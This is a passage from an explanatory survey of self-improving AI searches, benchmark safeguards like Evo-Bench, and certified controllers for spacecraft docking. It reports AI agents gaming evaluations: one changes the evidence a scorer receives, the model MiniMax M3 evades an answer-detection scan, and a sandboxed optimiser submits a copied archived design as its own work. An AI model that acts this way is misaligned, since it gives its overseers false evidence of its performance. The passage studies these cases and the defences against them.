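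This extended the method beyond coding. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59 per cent after people had adapted it to the task by hand, but the difference between 59 and 71 per cent was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0 also exaggerates the gain, because the first agent's only failure was not giving its answers in the required format. During the search, an agent that predicted acceptance for 99 per cent of the papers was right 49 per cent of the time, which means much of the rise required no judgement about the papers.

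The group then tested whether a better way of making improvements would carry over to a different task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, the median score was still 0 with the original modifying program held fixed, but reached 63 per cent with one evolved on paper review and robotics. When hyperagents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those that started with the evolved program reached 64 per cent and those without it reached 61 per cent, not a significant difference. The evolved program clearly gave a head start, but there is little evidence that it improved the final result.

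In another experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice, and in every run they soon produced a version of a known rule that favours agents with high scores or few offspring. These runs averaged 49 per cent over two tasks, compared with 43 per cent for random choice and 53 per cent for the handwritten rule, though none of these differences was significant.

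Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by one of the system's developers, says that such machines improve more when given more computing power and could soon outperform AI systems designed by hand. In later experiments, however, hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be responsible.

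Other systems change different parts of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) repeated the first stage of its search three times with one model, because a single run depends partly on chance. A script and several other agents checked the test records for cheating and confirmed no cases.

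### Does fixing the scorer control the result?

No matter how much of its own procedure a search rewrites, the designer can seem to control what evolves, because the designer fixes the scorer and selection follows it.

The problem with the first premise is that agents can affect the score even when the scorer's code is fixed. In the experiment with tool markers, no agent changed the scorer, but one changed the evidence that the scorer received. A designer therefore has to prevent agents from changing each signal the scorer uses, or confirm that signal in some other way.

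The second premise is only roughly true. The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed to choose some low-scoring agents as parents. When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, the designer no longer fixed how scores affected that choice.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because agents that behave very differently can earn almost the same score. Two of the hyperagents that reviewed papers were right 63 and 61 per cent of the time, but the first accepted 25 per cent of the papers and the second accepted 53 per cent. A scorer that measures only accuracy hardly distinguishes them, although the choice between them would matter a great deal to a conference.

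In a search that rewrites itself, agents with equal scores can also differ in what they later produce. On olympiad grading, the original agent and the hyperagents transferred from other tasks all started with a median score of 0, but only the transferred hyperagents' modifying programs led to good graders. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

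### How Evo-Bench separates evolution from scoring

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models can improve a harness. One model, the evolver, edits the harness that a second model uses to do the tasks. The evolver cannot change its own harness, so this is not strictly self-rewriting, but the problem of protecting the scorer is the same.

The evolver needs a lot of information to find out why a harness fails, so it can read the results, logs and expected answers for 160 practice tasks. It can write only to the evolving harness and a scratch area. For each test, the system runs a read-only copy of the harness in a fresh workspace, on tasks with the answers removed. Neither model can reach the scorer or the count of tests used so far. At the end, the system freezes the harness and tests it on 448 new tasks, without giving the evolver any feedback from them.

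Huang and colleagues focused on three kinds of cheating and introduced a safeguard against each:

| Kind of cheating | Safeguard | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Passing protected information to the model that does the tasks, or interfering with the scoring | Separate workspaces, read-only copies and a scorer out of reach | Practice answers written into the harness, though these would not help with the new tasks |
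| Finding the benchmark's answers online | A scan of everything that web and command tools return, with a score of zero for a confirmed match | Answers that match no known pattern |
| Disguising retrieved answers to get past the scan | A language model that reads the full records of every run | Anything that this reader misses or misjudges |

Some of the tasks are web searches, so Huang and colleagues could not simply block the web. The third safeguard detected one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3, evading the scan. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated MiniMax M3's result.

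The first safeguard is the strongest because it makes certain actions impossible as long as the separation works. The other two rely on detecting cheating after it has happened, so finding none is weaker evidence that none occurred.

The highest-scoring evolver, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, slightly below the 47.5 scored by a set of harnesses that people built. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In one run, the scores of three identical versions of a harness differed by up to 2.2 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's half-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is too small to show which is the better evolver.

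### Control without prediction

A designer can control some things about a search without predicting what will evolve. Software outside the evolving program can restrict its access to files and networks, limit its time and computing, score it and decide when it stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a strict time limit on each run. These limits apply to any agent the search produces, if the sandbox has no flaw an agent could exploit. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can halt the rest.

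Fixing the number of rounds in a search does not fix its cost. The hyperagent experiments fixed the number of rounds, but an evolved agent could call the language model more or fewer times within each round, up to a time limit. Anyone who needs to control the cost should therefore limit spending directly.

Evo-Bench shows that knowing such limits does little to help predict how a run will go. Each evolver had at most 20 tests, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. Qwen3.6-27B improved its harness to a score of 49.7 on the practice tasks by the tenth version. It then added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks and cut the score to 0.3. It recovered only to 45.4 and submitted that version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also submitted a version that had scored lower than its best.

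Elitism would have prevented both evolvers from submitting a version below their best recorded score. The designer could enforce it from outside by making the system return the highest-scoring version automatically, as Huang and colleagues recommend. Elitism would still not determine what the winning harness contained.

The hyperagents reinvented much the same rule for choosing parents in all five runs, so a designer who had seen the first four could reasonably have expected it in the fifth. But that prediction would be based on past runs, and it could fail with another language model or task.

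### Is it enough to test every version?

Testing every new version works well for catching obvious failures, without anyone having to predict what will evolve. When a change causes such a failure, the score drops, the archive still holds the earlier agents, and people can trace the change back through the agent's ancestors. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that can no longer edit code, and the crash on Evo-Bench showed up in the next score.

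Tests are much worse at finding rare faults. If an agent does something harmful on one task in 100, it has a 55 per cent chance of getting through 60 tasks without doing it, and a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200. Its descendants may then inherit the fault. More tests will not help if none of them measures the harm, such as when they check whether a program works but not whether it is secure.

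Testing also requires running the new version, so the sandbox has to contain agents that nobody has yet tested. People can review the changes too, since the Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 agents in two weeks, or about six a day. But Zhang and colleagues warn that future systems may change faster than people can audit them.

Requiring a proof again, as Schmidhuber did, would remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of tasks. But the proof would cover only what the designer had written down, as with AlphaEvolve's stricter scorers.

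## Checking the output independently of the search

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof for every change to its own program. Proving a property of one finished output is often much easier, and the proof need not involve the search that produced it. A certificate is data delivered with a solution that lets an independent checker confirm a stated property of that solution. If users accept only solutions whose certificates pass, they can rely on the stated property even when the search is unreliable.

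### A bound for one knapsack

Suppose a knapsack can carry a weight of 10 and there are four items to choose from:

| Item | Worth | Weight | Worth per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 50 | 3 | 16.7 |

A search returns B and D, which weigh 7 and are worth 90. If fractions of items were allowed, the best filling would take the items with the highest worth per unit of weight first: all of D, all of B and half of C, worth 50 + 40 + 15 = 105. Every selection of whole items would still be allowed, so none can be worth more than 105. The search's answer is therefore worth at least 90/105, or 85.7 per cent, of the optimum, however the search found it.

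A reader can confirm the figure of 105 without trusting the program that calculated it, using only a price of 5 per unit of weight. At that price, B makes a profit of 20 and D makes 35, while C breaks even and A makes a loss. No selection can therefore make a total profit above 55, and up to 10 units of weight costs at most 50, so no selection is worth more than 105. A price of 10 would give a bound of 120, which is weaker but still true. An evolutionary search could therefore look for the price too, because a bad price would only make the bound weaker.

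The bound can also make a solution look worse than it is. Checking all 16 possible selections here shows that 90 is the optimum.

### Long routes and slow bounds

Merz and Huhse (2008) apply the same idea to travelling salesman problems with up to 10 million cities. For each run, their method gives a proven limit on how far the tour can be from the optimum. On average, the tours are within about 1 per cent of the optimum.

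The tour and the bound can also come from different people, years apart. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is a problem with 1,904,711 places. Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour in October 2025 by adding the previous record tour to the population of his genetic algorithm. The new tour is 44 metres shorter, at about 7.516 million kilometres. The best lower bound, from June 2007, shows that Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the optimum.

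Checking can take a lot of computation, because someone first has to find the certificate. In the University of Waterloo's *Mona Lisa TSP Challenge*, a tour of 100,000 points draws the painting as a single line. Nagata's genetic algorithm found a tour of length 5,757,191 in March 2009. By July 2012 the lower bound on the optimal length had reached 5,757,084, 107 below Nagata's tour, but the last run had taken 11.5 years of processor time to raise the bound by 4. The team had also spent several days in 2011 verifying an earlier bound, mostly by independently checking the inequalities behind it.

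A gap of 107 between a tour's length and the lower bound may mean that a shorter tour exists or that the bound is too low, and these two numbers aren't enough to tell which. If the two are equal, the tour is optimal. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists such a tour of 9,152 places in Argentina, whose length and lower bound are both 837,479.

### Trusting the checker instead of the search

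Programmers use certificates to guard against ordinary bugs as well. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes LEDA, a software library whose developers adopted this approach around 1995. One of its programs pairs up points in a network, using each point at most once and only pairing points that have a link. Suppose it returns three pairs, along with three points that between them touch every link. Every pair must then use at least one of those three points, so no solution can have four pairs. (In some networks no such set of points exists, and the program supplies a more complicated certificate.)

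With such a checker, a bug goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong answer and the checker also fails to reject the certificate. If these two failures are independent and each occurs once in 1,000 cases, an error goes unnoticed once in a million. In an evolutionary search they are not independent, because selection favours candidates that exploit a loose check, as happened in AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs.

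The checker therefore has to be more reliable than an ordinary test program. LEDA's developers argued that their checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) proves checkers correct, which is feasible because they are much simpler than the programs whose results they check.

The designer also has to fix in advance what the certificate must prove. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model writes proofs about controllers, but its instructions forbid it to change the theorem, the definitions or the controller, or to add its own assumptions. A model that could edit the theorem could prove an easier one instead.

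Even a perfect checker does not help a search find improvements. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports an evolutionary run meant to raise a published bound of 0.3554 on the Korenblum constant, a number in complex analysis. A language model wrote the changes, and the Lean proof checker verified the results. Of 103 programs, 88 passed with the starting value unchanged and 15 failed. The model made only cosmetic edits and attempted no changes to the proof's structure.

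### A controller and its certificate

In the knapsack and route examples, the certificate comes after the solution, whereas proof-carrying evolution searches for both together. Jain and colleagues, who published the method in October 2026, tested it on docking a spacecraft, pursuing an evasive target, and turning a spacecraft to a chosen orientation.

In the docking problem, the spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the controller calculates the thrust by multiplying these by fixed numbers. The certificate is a formula V that gives each state a number, somewhat like an energy. V is zero when the spacecraft is at rest at the target and positive in every other state. The certificate makes three claims:

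- Each one-second step multiplies V by at most ρ, a number below 1.
- Every state in which V is at most c obeys a speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second at the target and higher further away.
- V is at most c at each of the mission's starting points.

Since V never rises, a spacecraft that starts within the limit c stays there and never breaks the speed limit at any step. The certificate also gives a docking time. A further inequality guarantees that V is at least α times the square of the state's size, where size combines distance and speed. If V starts at V₀, then after n steps

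size² ≤ ρⁿ × V₀ ÷ α.

Docking requires a size of at most 0.02, which means within 2 centimetres and 2 centimetres per second. The guaranteed docking time is the smallest n that brings the right-hand side down to 0.02² or less for the starting point with the largest V₀. In one typical design, ρ is 0.772, so V falls to about 1/18,600 of its starting value in 38 steps, which is enough for docking.

Checking the claims comes down to showing that certain quadratic expressions are never negative. The program does this by rewriting them as sums of squares. For example,

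4x² − 4xy + 3y² = (2x − y)² + 2y²,

and the right-hand side cannot be negative whatever x and y are. If one of the squares turns out to have a zero or negative coefficient, the program rejects the candidate. On docking and pursuit, the search makes this check in exact fractions, which takes milliseconds. On the attitude problem it uses faster approximate arithmetic and leaves the exact check until afterwards.

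Exact arithmetic matters even for counting steps. In one test with ρ at 0.99996, ordinary computer arithmetic gave a docking time of 10,000 steps, when the true bound was 10,001.

For the best run of each method, another program writes the sums of squares into a Lean file, and Lean confirms the algebra and the conclusions that follow from it. A companion proof on docking and pursuit confirms that the numbers in the certificate match the stated equations of motion. The program doesn't need a language model because every proof has the same form. When Jain and colleagues asked the open-weight model gpt-oss to write 11 such proofs, it completed none in 88 calls.

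Lean's guarantee holds only if the software around it reports the result correctly. Jain and colleagues' first audit searched the log that Lean prints for unapproved assumptions. Reviewers found that a file could print a false report into this log, and the audit accepted a proof of a false statement. The replacement audit gets the list of assumptions each theorem uses directly from Lean instead of from the log.

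A correct certificate can also be too loose to be useful. In early runs, a crude formula guaranteed docking within 9,484, 10,335 and 13,191 steps for three designs. A tighter calculation later lowered these limits to 535, 656 and 181 steps, which moved the third design from the worst guarantee to the best.

### Certifying during the search or afterwards

Jain and colleagues tested searching for good performance first and looking for a certificate at the end. They ran 20 searches on docking, using random mutation and no language model. The searches ranked designs by a simulation score based on thrust, docking time, final error and any speeding. The comparison searches used the same mutations and score but reserved three of the six elite places, which supply the parents, for certified designs.

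| Search | Designs checked | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cost alone | 10,120 | 0 |
| Half the elite places reserved for certified designs | 10,120 | 515 |
| New certificates sought for controllers from the first search | 9,399 | 2 |

The starting populations of the searches in the first row contained 560 designs, of which 144 had valid certificates. None of the 144 survived past the first generation, because the score did not favour certified designs.

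One possible explanation is that the first search produced good controllers with poor certificates. To test this, Jain and colleagues took the 9,399 controllers that appeared stable in a quick numerical screen and tried to find a new certificate for each, using standard methods that had worked on controllers from the starting populations (last row). They found two in 3.7 hours of computing. The search had therefore mostly moved to controllers for which these methods could not find a certificate, so checking at the end was too late.

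Jain and colleagues found no certificate for the other 9,397 controllers, but those controllers may still be safe. They also found none for a controller from a standard design method, although it never broke the speed limit in simulation. Their certificates all use a quadratic formula, and a different kind of certificate might succeed. An engineer could reasonably reject an uncertified controller for lack of evidence, but should not report that it has failed.

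Certified designs also improve more when the search optimizes the guarantee directly. With the places reserved, the median guaranteed docking time was 344 steps when the searches ranked designs by simulated cost and 152 when they ranked them by guaranteed docking time. All 20 runs used one docking problem, so the result is strong evidence about that problem but may not hold for others.

### How the search compared with classical design

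The main experiments gave part of the work to language models. On docking and pursuit, a model proposed about one design in eight and random mutation the rest. On the attitude problem the model's share was about one in five. These are median results over 19 or 20 runs:

| Method | Docking: guaranteed steps (lower is better) | Pursuit: guaranteed capture radius (lower is better) | Attitude: largest guaranteed error angle (higher is better) |
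|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 152 | 0.0414 | 98.7° |
| CMA-ES | 182 | 0.0445 | 105.2° |
| Standard classical design | 52 | 0.0339 | – |
| Classical design that also optimises the certificate | 40 | 0.0286 | – |
| Mutation with GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 | 105.2° |
| Hand-tuned controller | – | – | 126.9° |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat standard classical design in every run of docking and pursuit, mostly because it found better certificates. The standard methods chose their certificates by textbook rules, whereas Astra chose the controller and certificate together. Jain and colleagues therefore added a classical method that also adjusts the certificate to improve the guarantee. They could then no longer detect a difference from Astra on docking. On pursuit, Astra kept a lead of about 0.2 per cent, but a finer classical search later matched its result.

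CMA-ES stalled on docking because its initial step size came from the spread of the starting population, which was wide compared with the region where designs have certificates. Nearly every new design landed outside that region, so CMA-ES had almost no useful differences to rank, and the search typically stopped after 56 of its 534 proposals. Restarts and an initial step size 100 times smaller improved its median from 182 to 121 steps, still far behind classical design.

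On the attitude problem, none of the methods in the table came close to the hand-tuned controller, although the searches started from deliberately weak designs. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when it wrote every proposal, with a median of 115.7°, and one run reached 128.2°, slightly above the hand-tuned controller. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when it wrote every proposal because it kept suggesting near-copies of the same design.

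### When the model changes

The docking and pursuit proofs use a simplified model in which thrust changes the spacecraft's velocity at the end of each second. A real thruster that fires throughout the second also changes the spacecraft's position during that second. Jain and colleagues rechecked 24 designs under this more realistic assumption. All of them still had a certificate, but some guarantees became much weaker.

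Guaranteed capture radii grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six pursuit designs that had the best guarantees, and by factors of 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. A radius of 0.0286 multiplied by 2.9 becomes 0.083, while a radius of 0.0339 multiplied by 1.55 becomes only 0.053. The six designs that had ranked highest therefore lost their lead, and they also let the target get further away in simulation than the others did. This suggests that the search had fitted them closely to the simplified model, much as evolved robot controllers had fitted their simulators, although here every original proof remained correct.

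Another gap is that the original docking proofs allow any amount of thrust. With thrust limited to 0.2 metres per second squared, 11 of 12 docking designs still had a proof that V falls, though some took up to 2.2 times as long to dock. These proofs do not show that the speed-limit guarantee still holds under limited thrust. The pursuit designs have no proof for limited thrust, and Astra's pursuit design commanded more than four times the limit in simulation.

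Changes to the mission can remove a guarantee. When Jain and colleagues halved the strength of one thruster, only 1 of 20 designs from a version of the Astra search still passed the check, compared with all 20 from standard classical design. With a tighter speed limit, no design from either method passed.

Some projects list what their proofs do not cover. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) proves in Lean that certain changes to a program do not alter what its user observes. The proof is about an abstract model of the software that runs these programs. The paper names two remaining assumptions about how well the model matches the real software, so a reviewer knows what still needs testing.

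People also choose which property to prove. The docking certificate guarantees a speed limit and an arrival time but does not limit fuel use, so if fuel matters, someone has to notice the omission.

### A valid answer from a contaminated search

In a separate set of docking experiments, language models ran the whole search, and the exact checker again decided which designs to accept. Among four ways of organising the search with one language model, the best in one set of runs was the worst in the other. Runs cost from about 25 cents to 46 dollars each. All 28 final designs still passed the exact check and had Lean proofs.

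In an earlier pilot run, the optimiser's sandbox let it read the project's files. It found a design archived from a previous search and submitted it as its own, with all 24 numbers identical. After Jain and colleagues hid the files, a run from the same random seed produced a guarantee 2.6 times worse.

The copied design was as good a controller as before, so it would still have served someone who only wanted to dock a spacecraft. But Jain and colleagues excluded the run because it gave no evidence of how well the optimiser searches. An output check cannot detect copying, since it is designed to assess the output regardless of its origin. Later runs used a stricter sandbox that also hid the prompts and replies saved from earlier sessions.

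### Testing, statistics and proof

The pursuit problem shows how much a test result and a proven bound can differ. Jain and colleagues attacked one controller with a simulated target that tried to escape over 5,003 steps. In the later part of the attack, the state's size never exceeded 0.0133. The certificate guarantees only that the size eventually settles within about 0.0286, but this holds however the target uses its limited thrust. The true worst case in this model could lie anywhere between the two figures, and a stronger attack or a tighter certificate could narrow that range.

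Tests can also put a statistical bound on the failure rate. If a controller passes 299 independent tests drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, its failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a controller that failed at least 1 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

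Such a calculation assumes that someone chose the controller before running the tests. If a search produces 10,120 controllers and returns one that passed every test, that controller may have passed by chance. To keep the same 95 per cent confidence for all of them together, each would need about 1,220 tests instead of 299. Running fresh tests on only the returned controller would take fewer tests.

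A statistical bound also requires test cases drawn from a realistic distribution. For docking, engineers might measure how starting positions vary between missions. For pursuit there may be no such distribution, since an opponent who knows the controller's weakness can exploit it every time. A proof is particularly valuable there because it does not depend on how likely each manoeuvre is.

Proof is less useful when the doubt is about the equipment. For example, the docking certificates assume that each thruster delivers the commanded thrust. If one delivers only half, the check on the original equations will still pass, but firing the thruster on a test stand would reveal the fault.
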